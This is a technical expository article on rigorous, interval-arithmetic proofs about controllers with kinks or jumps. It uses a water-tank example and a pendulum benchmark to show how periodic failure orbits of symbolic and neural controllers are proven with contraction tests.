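# Computer-assisted proofs about neural-network controllers and other controllers that are differentiable almost everywhere

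## What is being proved, and why points without a derivative matter

A controller (or policy) is a function that takes the current state of a system and returns an action. For example, a thermostat switches a boiler on or off depending on the temperature, and a neural network trained to balance a pole on a cart takes four numbers and returns a force. The system being controlled is called the plant and is described by its equations of motion. In a computer-assisted proof, a program does the calculations that are too long to do by hand and strictly bounds every numerical error. The result is a theorem about how the plant and controller behave together.

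The technique is older than its use on controllers. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis* (Rychlik, 2026) traces it to 1982, when Oscar Lanford used a computer to prove that the Feigenbaum fixed point, an object from chaos theory, exists. Warwick Tucker did the same for the Lorenz attractor in 1999. Those proofs dealt with smooth functions, but controllers often have states at which no derivative exists, as do many neural networks, formulas with a cut-off output and decision trees. Many of the theorems one would like to apply to these controllers assume a derivative everywhere.

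### The closed loop

Plant and controller together form the closed loop. Write x_t for the state at step t, f for the plant and π for the controller. Then, in the notation of Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*,

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)) = g(x_t).

A single function g maps each state to the next, so the system's entire behavior from an initial state x_0 is the sequence x_0, g(x_0), g(g(x_0)) and so on.

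Real machines move continuously, so their closed loop is a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, π(x)). But a digital controller usually reads the state only every δ seconds and holds its action constant in between (a zero-order hold). *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) models neural controllers this way. With this hold, the state at one reading determines the state at the next, so the loop is again a map, but evaluating it requires solving a differential equation with error bounds.

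Simulators only approximate the differential equation x′ = f(x, u). The explicit Euler scheme replaces it with x_{k+1} = x_k + h·f(x_k, u_k), where u_k is the action and h is a small time step. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) proves theorems about maps of this kind. That is a legitimate choice, but a theorem about the simulator's map may not hold for the original differential equation.

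### Kinks and jumps in a water tank

A water tank makes an example small enough to check by hand. Let x be the water level in metres above a low mark, and let an action u change the level by u/2 per step, so that x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t/2. The controller is a network with two neurons, each of which applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z):

π(x) = 3·ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

The low-level neuron, ReLU(−x), is on when the water level is below 0 and makes the pump fill the tank. The high-level neuron, ReLU(x − 1), is on when the level is above 1 and makes the pump drain the tank. Between 0 and 1 both neurons are off and the pump is idle. ReLU is continuous but has no derivative at zero, where its slope changes from 0 to 1. Such a point is called a kink, and π has one at x = 0 and another at x = 1. The kinks divide the range of water levels into three intervals, called the linear regions of the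 network. Within each region, every neuron stays on or stays off, and π is given by a single affine formula.

A pump has limited power, so suppose the action must stay between −2 and 2. Clipping replaces any value outside that range with the nearer limit, which adds two more kinks, at x = −2/3 and x = 2.

| Level x | Neuron on | Action after clipping | Next level | Slope of next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
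| below −2/3 | low-level | 2 | x + 1 | 1 |
| −2/3 to 0 | low-level | −3x | −x/2 | −1/2 |
| 0 to 1 | none | 0 | x | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | high-level | 2 − 2x | 1 | 0 |
| above 2 | high-level | −2 | x − 1 | 1 |

With two state variables, a neuron in the first layer switches along a line instead of at a point, and in deeper layers the switching lines bend. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of a linear region that are not equivalent. Its example, a network with six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), has seven regions if one counts the neurons' on-off patterns, but three under three of the other definitions. On-off patterns are convenient for proofs because a program can replace the whole network with one formula for each pattern. However, the network's function need not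 have a kink where the pattern changes. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which is smooth, although both neurons switch at zero.

Kinks can also come from the system being controlled. The pendulum simulator that Cyranka and colleagues study clips angular velocity to between −8 and 8, so its closed loop would have kinks even with a smooth controller.

Decision trees behave worse. If we replace the network with a tree that returns 1 when the level is below 0.5 and −1 otherwise, a level of 0.499 leads to 0.999, while a level of 0.5 leads to 0. The function itself is discontinuous at 0.5, and no choice of slope describes what happens across this jump.

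### Three kinds of claim

Theorems about closed loops come in three kinds, and the tank has an example of each. The first kind shows that a particular trajectory exists. Under the tree, for example, the level can alternate between 0 and 0.5 forever, which is a periodic orbit. The second kind shows that no trajectory from a given set does a certain thing. Under the network, for example, no trajectory that starts between −0.1 and 0.2 rises above 0.3 within ten steps. The third kind shows that trajectories never leave a region. Under the network, for example, a level that starts between 0 and 1 stays in that range.

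These correspond roughly to falsification, reachability analysis and certificate functions in the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026). A falsifier needs only one bad trajectory, found by any method. Reachability analysis has to cover every state in the starting set, so it computes a set that contains all states the loop can enter, usually within a limited number of steps. A claim that the loop never leaves a region holds for all time, yet it can take less computation to prove, because for a map g it is enough to check one step. If g sends every state in the region back into the region, a loop that starts there stays there.

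Simulation establishes none of these claims. It can't establish the claims about whole sets because there are infinitely many starting states and a simulation tries only finitely many. Nor can it establish the existence claim, because it produces rounded numbers and the true trajectory may differ from them. In ordinary double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, which is enough to make a tree with a threshold of 0.3 take the wrong branch. In the tank, under the tree controller, starting at −0.001 instead of 0 leads to a cycle between 0.499 and 0.999, so even the smallest downward error at the start puts the water about a metre too high at every second step.

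A simulation that repeats itself is also weak evidence of a periodic orbit. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so any deterministic simulation must eventually return to a state it has visited before, even if the true system has no periodic orbit.

A simulation can also behave differently from the differential equation it approximates. Rychlik describes a system of two equations whose solution from the point (1, 1) decays to zero. Heun's method, a standard numerical scheme, fails to reproduce that decay with a time step of 0.1. It multiplies small deviations in the faster variable by about 2.5 at each step, and the computed values end up cycling near 4.61, 7.21, 3.97 and 6.97. The cycle is a real property of the scheme but not of the differential equation, and this can't be detected from the simulated numbers alone.

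### Computing with intervals

Interval arithmetic accounts for the difference between the computed number and the true one by storing two machine numbers, a lower and an upper bound, and calculating with the pair. To add [a, b] and [c, d], the program rounds a + c down and b + d up, so the resulting interval always contains the true sum. Other operations follow the same rule. ReLU turns [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

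Suppose the network controls the tank and the level x is somewhere in [−0.1, 0.2]. Then −x lies in [−0.2, 0.1], so the low-level neuron returns something in [0, 0.1]. The high-level neuron's input is at most −0.8, so it returns 0. The action therefore lies in [0, 0.3], and the next level in [−0.1, 0.2] + [0, 0.15] = [−0.1, 0.35]. These bounds are valid even though the starting interval contains the kink at 0, because the calculation used only the network's values, not its derivative.

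The computed interval contains the true set of next levels, which the table gives as [0, 0.2], but is wider. This is because x enters the sum twice, once as the level and once through the action, and interval arithmetic lets the two vary independently. It pairs the highest level with the strongest filling, which never occur together. Equivalent formulas can therefore give different intervals. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) compares different ways of writing the same function. For x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1], the form (x₁ + x₂)² gives [0, 4], while the expanded form x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² gives [−2, 4].

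The loss grows with each step. Two more steps of the tank give [−0.1, 0.5] and then [−0.1, 0.65], while the true set stays at [0, 0.2]. This growth of intervals when a function is applied repeatedly is called the wrapping effect. In two or more dimensions it also has a geometric cause. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* illustrates this with a classical example by Ramon Moore, in which a small square of states, 0.1 wide, merely rotates. After a turn of 45 degrees the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide, about 0.141. Turning that box by another 45 degrees and enclosing it again gives a width of 0.2, and a third turn gives 0.283. After a full revolution the width is 1.6, sixteen times the true width.

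The boxes can keep growing even when the system is stable. If each turn also shrank the square by a tenth, the true states would converge to a point, but the boxes would still grow by 27 per cent a step. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) explains that, for a linear map with matrix A, the widths of the boxes depend on the absolute values of the entries of A, so they don't reflect the cancellation between positive and negative entries that keeps the true states small.

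There are two main ways to tighten the bounds, and both work for the tank. The first is to keep more information than a box does. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe encloses each undecided neuron between two straight lines, so the bounds on its output still depend on x. For inputs z between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, ReLU(z) lies below the chord u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ) and above αz, for any α from 0 to 1. In the tank, z = −x runs from −0.2 to 0.1, and the chord bounds the action above by 0.2 − x. The next level is then at most x + (0.2 − x)/2 = 0.1 + x/2, which never exceeds 0.2. With α = 2/3, the action is at least −2x, so the next level is at least 0, and both bounds on the next level are now exact.

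The other solution is to split the starting set. If it is split at the kink, [−0.1, 0] follows the formula −x/2 and maps to [0, 0.05], while [0, 0.2] is unchanged, so the result is again exact. Splitting elsewhere also helps, because a smaller box leaves fewer neurons whose inputs could fall on either side of a kink, but the number of boxes rises steeply with the number of state variables.

### Why "almost everywhere" is not enough

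A function is differentiable almost everywhere if the points without a derivative form a set of volume zero (length zero on a line, area zero in a plane). All the controllers so far qualify. The tank under its network has four levels without a derivative, −2/3, 0, 1 and 2. A level drawn at random will miss them all, but that does not mean a proof can ignore them.

An orbit can hit the exceptional points even though they have volume zero, because it is a sequence of separate points that also has volume zero, not a random sample. In the tank, every start between 1 and 2 leads in one step to the level 1, which is a kink, and the water stays there. Starts above 2 come down a metre at a time and finish at the same place. Every trajectory from above 1 therefore ends in the exceptional set, even though that set has length zero. The flat piece of the table causes this, because a slope of 0 sends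 a whole interval of states to one point.

Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) point out in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* that the numbers a computer can store also form a set of volume zero, so a property that holds almost everywhere may fail at every one of them. They construct a program for which automatic differentiation, the standard way for software to compute derivatives, returns a wrong slope at all of these numbers. A milder case is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose slope at 0 is 1. Common libraries return 0 there because they take the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0. They also prove that for networks with a bias in every neuron, the computed derivative is right wherever one exists. But that theorem concerns derivatives with respect to the network's weights, and a proof about a controller needs derivatives with respect to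 the state.

When the velocity jumps, the state can go to infinity even if a function measuring its distance from the origin decreases along the motion almost everywhere. Della Rossa, Goebel and colleagues (2020), in *Piecewise structure of Lyapunov functions and densely checked decrease conditions*, study a system in the plane that switches between two linear laws of motion on the diagonals. Such a function V decreases along the motion at every point off the diagonals. On both sides of the diagonal x₁ = x₂, however, the motion pushes the state onto that line. At a point (s, s) with s > 0, the two laws prescribe the velocities (−1.3s, 4.7s) and (4.7s, −1.3s). Their average is (1.7s, 1.7s), so the state slides outward along the diagonal to infinity.

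They also prove that checking the decrease almost everywhere is enough if the right-hand side of the differential equation is continuous, so that it may have kinks but no jumps. The exceptional points form a set of measure zero, so each one is a limit of points where the inequality holds, and continuity carries the inequality over to it.

Cyranka and colleagues write that their method works as long as the set of points without a derivative is small. Their existence proofs use a contraction test, which shows that a Newton-like map shrinks a small ball. The theorem behind this test requires a continuous derivative on the whole ball. If the set is small, such a ball probably exists, but the proof is valid because their code checks for kinks and stops with an error if an interval contains one.

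A proof can deal with a kink in four ways. It can avoid the kink, as above, by proving that the states in question lie in a region where the derivative exists. It can enclose all the slopes at the kink, which for the tank at level 1 means every value from 0 to 1, and show that the conclusion holds for each (the generalised Jacobian makes this precise). It can split the states at the kink and treat each piece with its own formula. Or it can use a condition that doesn't involve derivatives, such as the requirement that g map a region into itself.

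## A pendulum steered by a formula: proving that a bad orbit exists

Proving that a bad trajectory exists requires examining only that trajectory and its immediate surroundings. Cyranka and colleagues applied this idea to controllers in 2023. They search for trajectories on which a trained controller fails, then prove with interval arithmetic that these trajectories exist. Their simplest system is a pendulum that a motor should balance upright. They prove that, under several controllers with good average scores, the pendulum can rotate forever instead.

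### The pendulum and its two simulators

Let θ be the pendulum's angle from upright in radians, ω its angular velocity and u the motor's torque. With a rod of length 1, a mass of 1 and gravity set to 10, the equations of motion are

θ′ = ω,  ω′ = 15 sin θ + 3u.

The motor's torque must stay between −2 and 2, so it contributes at most 6 to the acceleration. Gravity contributes more than that once sin θ exceeds 0.4, about 24 degrees from upright. Beyond that angle the motor cannot hold the pendulum, and a controller has to swing it back and forth to gain speed if it starts at the bottom.

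The task is a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a controller by trial and reward. Farama's *Pendulum* documentation gives the reward for each step as −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²), with θ between −π and π. The best reward is therefore 0, for standing still upright, and the worst is about −16.3. An episode lasts 200 steps and starts at a random angle with a velocity between −1 and 1. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

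Cyranka and colleagues use two simulators. Write clip₂(z) for z cut off at −2 and 2, and clip₈(z) for z cut off at −8 and 8. Both simulators compute the next velocity as

ω_{k+1} = clip₈(ω_k + h(15 sin θ_k + 3 clip₂(u_k))).

The explicit Euler scheme then updates the angle using the old velocity, θ_{k+1} = θ_k + hω_k, while the semi-implicit scheme uses the new one, θ_{k+1} = θ_k + hω_{k+1}. The original benchmark uses the semi-implicit scheme with h = 0.05, and the controllers below were trained on that simulator. For a given controller, each scheme defines a map g(h, ·) from one state (θ, ω) to the next.

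### A formula that divides by cos θ

The first controller comes from *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, 2021), which searches directly for short formulas that can serve as controllers in place of a network. The motivation is that people can understand a short formula and predict its behavior, whereas a network composes thousands of nonlinear operations. For the pendulum the formula is

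u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27.

The formula is undefined when the pendulum is horizontal, because it divides by cos θ, which is then 0. Near the horizontal, the quotient is so large in magnitude that clipping limits the torque to −2 or 2, and the sign changes as the pendulum passes through. For example, if the pendulum falls through the horizontal at θ = π/2 with a velocity of 4, the torque jumps from −2 to 2.

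The change of sign also explains how the formula can fail. When the pendulum rotates fast in the positive direction, the term −3.12ω/cos θ outweighs the other terms. It brakes the pendulum in the upper half of the circle, where cos θ is positive, and drives it forward in the lower half, where cos θ is negative. If the torque is at its limit all the way round, the braking removes as much energy as the driving adds, so the pendulum can keep turning.

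Cyranka and colleagues also derive formulas of their own, without a division by cos θ. They train a deep network, let an evolutionary search find short formulas that imitate it, and then tune the constants in these formulas to raise the return. The tuning matters, since one imitation had a mean return of only −1,061 before it. They tune in two ways, by gradient descent through the simulator and with CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser. One result of gradient descent is

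u = −((1.30ω + 4.18 sin θ) cos θ + 0.36 sin θ)/0.52.

### Searching for a bad trajectory

The search doesn't have to be rigorous, because the proof comes afterwards. CMA-ES looks for the starting state whose trajectory has the largest total penalty, which for the pendulum is the negative of the return. The goal is a persistent solution, a trajectory that stays more than a fixed distance ε from the upright position for the whole episode. The program takes the worst candidates, picks out a stretch that nearly returns to its starting state, and applies Newton's method to close the gap. If that produces an approximate periodic orbit, the program tries to prove that a true one lies nearby. If not, it simulates the candidate in interval arithmetic, as the next section describes.

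In the worst trajectory, the pendulum can simply hang motionless at the bottom. For a formula with nine operations, the search found a return of −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps in the training simulator, which is −1,000π², the penalty for staying there for the whole run. The formula above allows this because every term contains sin θ or ω. Both are zero when the pendulum is at rest at the bottom, so the torque is zero too, which proves without a computer that this bad solution exists.

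### Turning an orbit into a zero

A rotation that repeats after m steps consists of m states x₀, …, x_{m−1}, each of which the simulator maps to the next. The last state must lead back to the first, except that the angle has grown by 2πj if the pendulum has made j turns. Moving everything to one side gives a function that is zero exactly when the states form such an orbit:

G₁(x₀, …, x_{m−1}) = (x₀ − g(h, x_{m−1}) + (2πj, 0), x₁ − g(h, x₀), …, x_{m−1} − g(h, x_{m−2})).

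Cyranka and colleagues' definition has an indexing error in both the preprint and the conference version. It lists the m + 1 states from x₀ to x_m but places them in a space that holds only m. The version above uses m states throughout, which agrees with their data. They list an orbit with m = 28 that starts at θ = 3.94871 and ω = 8. From there, 28 steps of the explicit scheme bring the pendulum back to within 0.00004 radians of its start.

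One could instead apply g 28 times and look for a state that returns to itself. That problem has only two unknowns, but the intervals would grow with every application because of the wrapping effect. In G₁ each component applies g only once, so the widths don't build up, but the system is larger. It has 56 unknowns for 28 steps, and 3,678 for the longest explicit-scheme orbit of the Landajuela controller discussed below.

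### The contraction test

Suppose that x̄ is an approximate zero of G, found by ordinary computation. Newton's method would improve it by subtracting DG(x̄)⁻¹G(x̄), where DG is the matrix of first derivatives. The test uses a fixed matrix A close to that inverse and studies the map

T(x) = x − A·G(x).

If A is invertible, T leaves a point where it is exactly when G is zero there. The theorem of Cyranka and colleagues requires G to be continuously differentiable on an open set containing the ball of radius r* around x̄, and it uses three bounds:

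- ‖A·G(x̄)‖ ≤ Y
- ‖I − A·DG(x̄)‖ ≤ Z₀
- ‖A·(DG(x) − DG(x̄))‖ ≤ Z₂ for every x in the ball

Here ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value of any entry of a vector, or the largest row sum of absolute values of a matrix. Y is how far T moves the guess, Z₀ measures the error in the approximate inverse, and Z₂ measures how much the derivative changes across the ball. If Z₀ + Z₂ < 1 and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) ≤ r*, then G has exactly one zero in the ball, and it lies within Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) of the guess.

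The proof is short. The derivative of T is I − A·DG(x), which equals

(I − A·DG(x̄)) − A·(DG(x) − DG(x̄)).

Its norm is therefore at most Z = Z₀ + Z₂ everywhere in the ball. By the mean value inequality, T maps any two points of the ball at distance d to points at distance at most Zd. Since Z is below 1, T is a contraction on the ball.

T must also map the ball into itself. If x is at most r from x̄, then T(x) is at most Zr from T(x̄), which is at most Y from x̄. So T(x) is within Y + Zr of x̄, and this is no more than r if r ≥ Y/(1 − Z). By Banach's fixed point theorem, there is then exactly one point x* in the ball with T(x*) = x*, and repeated application of T converges to it.

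A fixed point x* of T satisfies A·G(x*) = 0. To conclude that G(x*) = 0, we also need to know that A sends no nonzero vector to zero. Hénot and Takayasu (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems*, point out that this needs no separate check in finite dimensions. Any matrix whose distance from the identity is below 1 is invertible. This applies to A·DG(x̄), so the square matrix A is invertible too.

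Their version combines Z₀ and Z₂ into a single bound, and only the bounds need interval arithmetic. Ordinary rounded arithmetic is good enough for the guess x̄ and the matrix A, because a poor choice can make the test fail but cannot make it prove something false. In their first example, an equilibrium of a system of three equations, Y is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the bound on the derivative of T is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The distance from the guess to the true equilibrium is therefore smaller than the spacing between ordinary machine numbers near 1.

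A case with one kink shows the test at work. The function f(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, x) sends 1 to −1 and −1 back to 1. Suppose a simulation has suggested the approximate cycle (1.001, −0.999). Then

G(x₀, x₁) = (x₀ − f(x₁), x₁ − f(x₀)),

and at the guess G = (0.001, 0.003). The slope of f is −2 at 1.001 and 0 at −0.999, so

DG = [[1, 0], [2, 1]],  A = DG⁻¹ = [[1, 0], [−2, 1]].

Multiplying gives A·G = (0.001, 0.001), so Y = 0.001. Z₀ is 0 because A is the exact inverse. Z₂ is also 0 if the ball contains no kink, because f is a straight line on either side of zero. The kink at zero lies 0.999 from the second coordinate of the guess, so any ball with a radius below 0.999 avoids it. The test proves that exactly one cycle lies in the ball and that it is within 0.001 of the guess. The true distance from the guess to (1, −1) is also 0.001.

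The idea predates computer-assisted work on controllers. Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020), in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*, trace it to an interval version of Newton's method that Krawczyk developed in 1969. Moore recognised in 1977 that this method could prove that a solution exists and is unique. They also stress that a failed test does not rule out a zero near the guess.

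### When the step size has to vary

With a fixed step size, the test sometimes fails even though the simulated orbit seems to close. Cyranka and colleagues explain this with the harmonic oscillator ẍ = −x, whose exact solution returns to its starting state after every full turn. In polar coordinates its radius stays constant and its angle grows at rate 1, so k Euler steps of size h in these coordinates turn the state by exactly kh. With h = 0.05, 126 steps turn it by 6.3, which is about 0.017 more than a full circle. Because π is irrational, no number of these steps adds up to a whole number of turns, so the simulated oscillator never returns exactly to its starting state.

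A step of 2π/126, about 0.04987, would close the orbit after 126 steps. The second version of the method therefore treats h as an unknown:

G₂(h, x₀, …, x_{m−1}) = (η(x₀), G₁(x₀, …, x_{m−1})), with h variable in G₁.

The extra unknown requires an extra equation, η(x₀) = 0, and Cyranka and colleagues take η to be linear. For example, η could fix the angle of the first state at its guessed value, so that the starting point cannot shift along the orbit. Proofs about differential equations use the same device when the period is unknown. *Computer-assisted proofs of periodic solutions of state-dependent delay equations beyond perturbative regimes* (van den Berg, Breden and colleagues, 2026) solves for the period together with the orbit and adds a phase condition to fix the starting point.

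A successful test of G₂ proves less than a test of G₁, because it shows only that the simulator has a periodic orbit for some step size near the intended one. The simulator may have none at the intended step size. Cyranka and colleagues list 109 periodic orbits for their own ten pendulum formulas, and 52 of these have the exact intended step size. Their theorems about two of the formulas include only step sizes for which they have an exact proof.

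### What the code does at kinks and jumps

The pendulum's simulator has kinks where clipping begins, and the Landajuela controller adds a jump at the horizontal. Cyranka and colleagues' Julia code for g therefore returns an error if the input interval contains a point where g is undefined or not smooth. A computation that finishes without an error proves that g is smooth on the whole interval.

For clip₂, this leaves three cases. An interval entirely above 2 gives the constant 2 with slope 0, an interval entirely below −2 gives −2 with slope 0, and an interval strictly between the limits passes through unchanged with slope 1. The program stops if the interval contains −2 or 2. It also stops at a division if the interval for cos θ contains 0.

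Computing Z₂ requires the derivative on an interval around every state of the orbit, so the program checks the whole ball during that computation. It usually starts with r* = 10⁻⁴ and reduces the radius if the ball touches a kink or if Z₂ is too large. The radius cannot fall below Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂), so a more accurate guess allows a smaller ball, which is less likely to touch a kink.

Many of the proven orbits contain states with a velocity of exactly 8, the limit. These states need not prevent a proof. The simulator clips the new velocity, so the kink of g lies where ω + h(15 sin θ + 3 clip₂(u)) equals 8 or −8, not where ω itself does. A state may have the velocity 8 as long as the value before clipping was clearly larger.

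As an example, the table gives selected states from the 28-step orbit for the Landajuela controller under the explicit scheme with h = 0.05, with full turns removed from the angle.

| Step | Angle θ | Velocity ω | Torque | Next velocity before clipping | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.949 | 8 | 2 | 7.758 | rising, 46° past the bottom |
| 2 | 4.737 | 7.357 | −2 | 6.308 | 1.4° above the horizontal |
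| 12 | 0.432 | 1.969 | −2 | 1.983 | slowest state, 25° past the top |
| 21 | 1.601 | 4.199 | 2 | 5.249 | falling, 1.7° below the horizontal |
| 24 | 2.387 | 7.235 | 2 | 8.049 | about to reach the velocity limit |
| 27 | 3.549 | 8 | 2 | 8.003 | last state before the orbit repeats |

The last row has the smallest margin, since the velocity before clipping exceeds the limit of 8 by only 0.003. Within a ball of radius 10⁻⁴ that velocity changes by less than 0.0002, so it stays above 8 and clipping returns the constant 8 throughout the ball. The orbit also crosses the horizontal twice without landing on it. Its nearest state is 0.024 radians from the horizontal, much farther than the ball's radius.

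At all 28 states of the orbit, the formula's output is outside the torque limits, so the torque is clipped to 2 or −2. The clipped output therefore has zero slope at these states, and the proof does not use the formula's derivative. Any other controller, whether a formula, a network or a tree, has the same periodic orbit if its output is above 2 at the same nine states and below −2 at the other nineteen.

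### What the theorems establish

For the Landajuela controller, Cyranka and colleagues prove that periodic orbits exist under both schemes with step sizes of 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.001, and under the explicit scheme with 0.05. In each orbit, the pendulum makes one full turn before the states repeat. The shortest orbit has 28 steps, while the one under the explicit scheme with a step size of 0.001 has 1,839.

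The theorem also establishes that every step on these orbits incurs a penalty of at least 0.198, so the return tends to minus infinity as the episode gets longer. This bound uses the formula's output before clipping. At the state with the smallest penalty on the orbit that sets the bound, the formula returns a torque of about −7.2, but the motor can apply only −2. The benchmark's reward uses the torque actually applied, which reduces the penalty at that state to about 0.15, and the return still tends to minus infinity.

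Two more theorems concern formulas that Cyranka and colleagues derived themselves. The formula quoted above, tuned by gradient descent, has periodic orbits under the semi-implicit scheme with h = 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125, and under the explicit scheme with h = 0.025 and 0.0125. A second formula, tuned with CMA-ES, has periodic orbits under the explicit scheme with h = 0.05 and 0.0125. The minimum cost per step is 0.18 for the first formula and 0.20 for the second.

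Only one of these results concerns the simulator used to train the controllers, the semi-implicit scheme with h = 0.05. In that simulator, the formula tuned by gradient descent has five listed orbits of 35 to 38 steps. Cyranka and colleagues found no such orbit there for the Landajuela controller, and all 100 trajectories they simulated from rest settled upright. The other proven orbits matter to someone who moves a controller to a different simulator or to a machine.

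The mean returns show the same pattern. Each entry is a mean over 100 episodes with its standard deviation.

| Controller | Semi-implicit, h = 0.05 (training) | Explicit, h = 0.05 | Semi-implicit, h = 0.025 | Explicit, h = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landajuela formula | −150 ± 87 | −703 ± 445 | −318 ± 190 | −994 ± 777 |
| Formula tuned by gradient descent | −207 ± 183 | −604 ± 490 | −431 ± 396 | −910 ± 853 |
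| Formula tuned with CMA-ES | −165 ± 113 | −659 ± 461 | −331 ± 225 | −1,020 ± 801 |
| Network with 10 neurons | −157 ± 99 | −304 ± 308 | −311 ± 196 | −290 ± 169 |
| Deep network | −149 ± 86 | −138 ± 77 | −298 ± 171 | −278 ± 156 |

In the training simulator, the Landajuela formula performs as well as the deep network. Under the explicit scheme with the same step size, the formula's mean return falls to −703, while the deep network's mean return hardly changes. An episode spent entirely on the 28-step orbit would return about −950, so a mean of −703 suggests that more than half of the episodes end in some kind of rotation.

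The returns in the two columns for h = 0.025 can't be compared directly with the others, because halving the step doubles the number of steps in the same time and so about doubles the penalty. That would explain why the deep network goes from −149 to −298. Under the semi-implicit scheme, the Landajuela formula's return of −318 is also close to twice −150, so nearly all of the loss in that column comes from counting more steps. Cyranka and colleagues write that the formula's performance changes dramatically when the step is halved, but the damage comes from changing the scheme.

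The orbits at small step sizes suggest that the differential equation itself has a rotation lasting about 1.85 seconds, so the crudeness of the explicit scheme is probably not to blame. The time for one rotation, which is the number of steps multiplied by h, is 1.66 seconds at h = 0.01 and 1.84 at h = 0.001 under the explicit scheme, and 2.02 and 1.87 under the semi-implicit scheme. The two schemes' times get closer together as the step shrinks. If the differential equation does have this rotation, the formula has a real defect that did not show up in the coarse training simulator. The theorems don't prove this, since each is about a simulator's map with a particular step size.

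### Existence does not imply stability

An orbit is stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close. This matters in practice because no real pendulum starts exactly on an orbit. The contraction test doesn't prove stability. Cyranka and colleagues write that all the periodic orbits they prove to exist are necessarily stable, on the grounds that the search found them by simulation, but this argument has a gap.

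The function f(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, x) is again a simple counterexample. Besides its cycle between 1 and −1, it has a fixed point at 1/3, where the slope is −2, so small deviations double at every step. A simulation that starts at 0.33 moves away and reaches the cycle at the ninth step. The contraction test still proves that the fixed point exists. With the guess 0.33, G(x) = x − f(x) = 3x − 1 and A = 1/3, the test gives Y = 0.0033 and Z₀ = Z₂ = 0 for any radius below 0.33.

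For an orbit of m states, stability depends on the product of the derivative matrices of g along the orbit. This product describes how a small deviation from the orbit changes over one period. The orbit is stable if all eigenvalues of the product are smaller than 1 in absolute value, and unstable if any is larger. The contraction test needs only that no eigenvalue equals 1, because DG₁ is singular exactly when some nonzero deviation returns unchanged after a period.

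Newton's method doesn't distinguish stable orbits from unstable ones either. The search may find a trajectory that rotates for a long time, and the correction step may then converge to an unstable orbit in the same region. Cyranka and colleagues plot a trajectory that follows an unstable periodic orbit before settling upright after almost 18 seconds.

The 28-step orbit of the Landajuela controller is unstable. Multiplying the derivatives along it shows that a deviation of 0.0001 in the starting angle grows to about 0.0009 after one turn. The torque is at its limit at every state of the orbit, so a pendulum that reaches the top slightly early or late receives the same torque as one that arrives on time. The controller therefore does not correct the deviation, and the slow passage over the top magnifies it. Clipping the velocity at 8 removes any deviation in velocity near the bottom, but not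 the deviation in angle.

The failure can still be harmful. A simulation that starts near the orbit drifts away within a few turns, but it can keep rotating in a slightly different pattern. In simulations, many starting states end up rotating, and the low returns support this. The theorem proves only that one exactly repeating rotation exists. Proving that a whole neighbourhood of states keeps rotating would require either a stable orbit with interval bounds on its eigenvalues or a region that the closed loop never leaves.

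The comparison between formulas and networks also depends on the search. Cyranka and colleagues found no stable periodic orbit and no especially long persistent solution for the deep network on the pendulum. The worst return they found for it over 1,000 steps of the explicit scheme was −401, compared with −5,391 for the Landajuela formula. This is good evidence that the network is more robust, but it does not prove that the network has no such orbits or solutions.

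### Which controllers the method covers

Cyranka and colleagues require the set of points without a derivative to be small, and they name ReLU networks, decision trees and systems in closed form as examples. They don't define "small", but it must mean more than volume zero, the most obvious reading. Adding up the functions |x − q| over all rationals q, with weights that shrink fast enough, gives a continuous function with a kink at every rational number. The rationals have length zero, but every interval contains one, so the code would stop with an error on every ball.

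The controllers they name don't have this problem. A finite ReLU network has finitely many neurons, a finite tree has finitely many thresholds, and a clipped formula has a few clipping limits. The states at which any of these controllers switches form a closed set, so every state outside the set is a positive distance from it. Every orbit that misses the set therefore has a ball around it in which the closed loop is smooth. This depends on the orbit missing the set, and the size of the set doesn't determine whether it does.

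In the water tank from the previous section, the water level can settle at 1, where the network has a kink. Every ball around this level contains the kink, so the test can't be applied. A later section deals with such solutions.

Under the decision tree, the tank has a single jump, at 0.5, and the contraction test still fails. The cycle between 0 and 0.5 contains the jump. The other cycles, such as the one between 0.1 and 0.6, avoid it but are not isolated, because every pair x and x + 0.5 with x between 0 and 0.5 forms a cycle. For these cycles, the matrix DG is [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], which has no inverse. The test has to fail for them because it can succeed only when there is no other cycle nearby.

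Even when an orbit is isolated and misses every kink, the test may fail in practice because the orbit passes too close to one. The test uses one radius for all states, so the state closest to a kink limits that radius. An orbit with 1,839 states has many more chances to pass close to a kink than one with 28, and in a large network every neuron adds a possible kink at every state. Higher precision can help because it reduces Y, which allows a smaller radius.

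The rule that stops the program can also reject a smooth function because of how the code expresses it. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, but a program that checks each ReLU separately stops if the interval for x contains zero. Rewriting the function as x removes the error without changing the controller.

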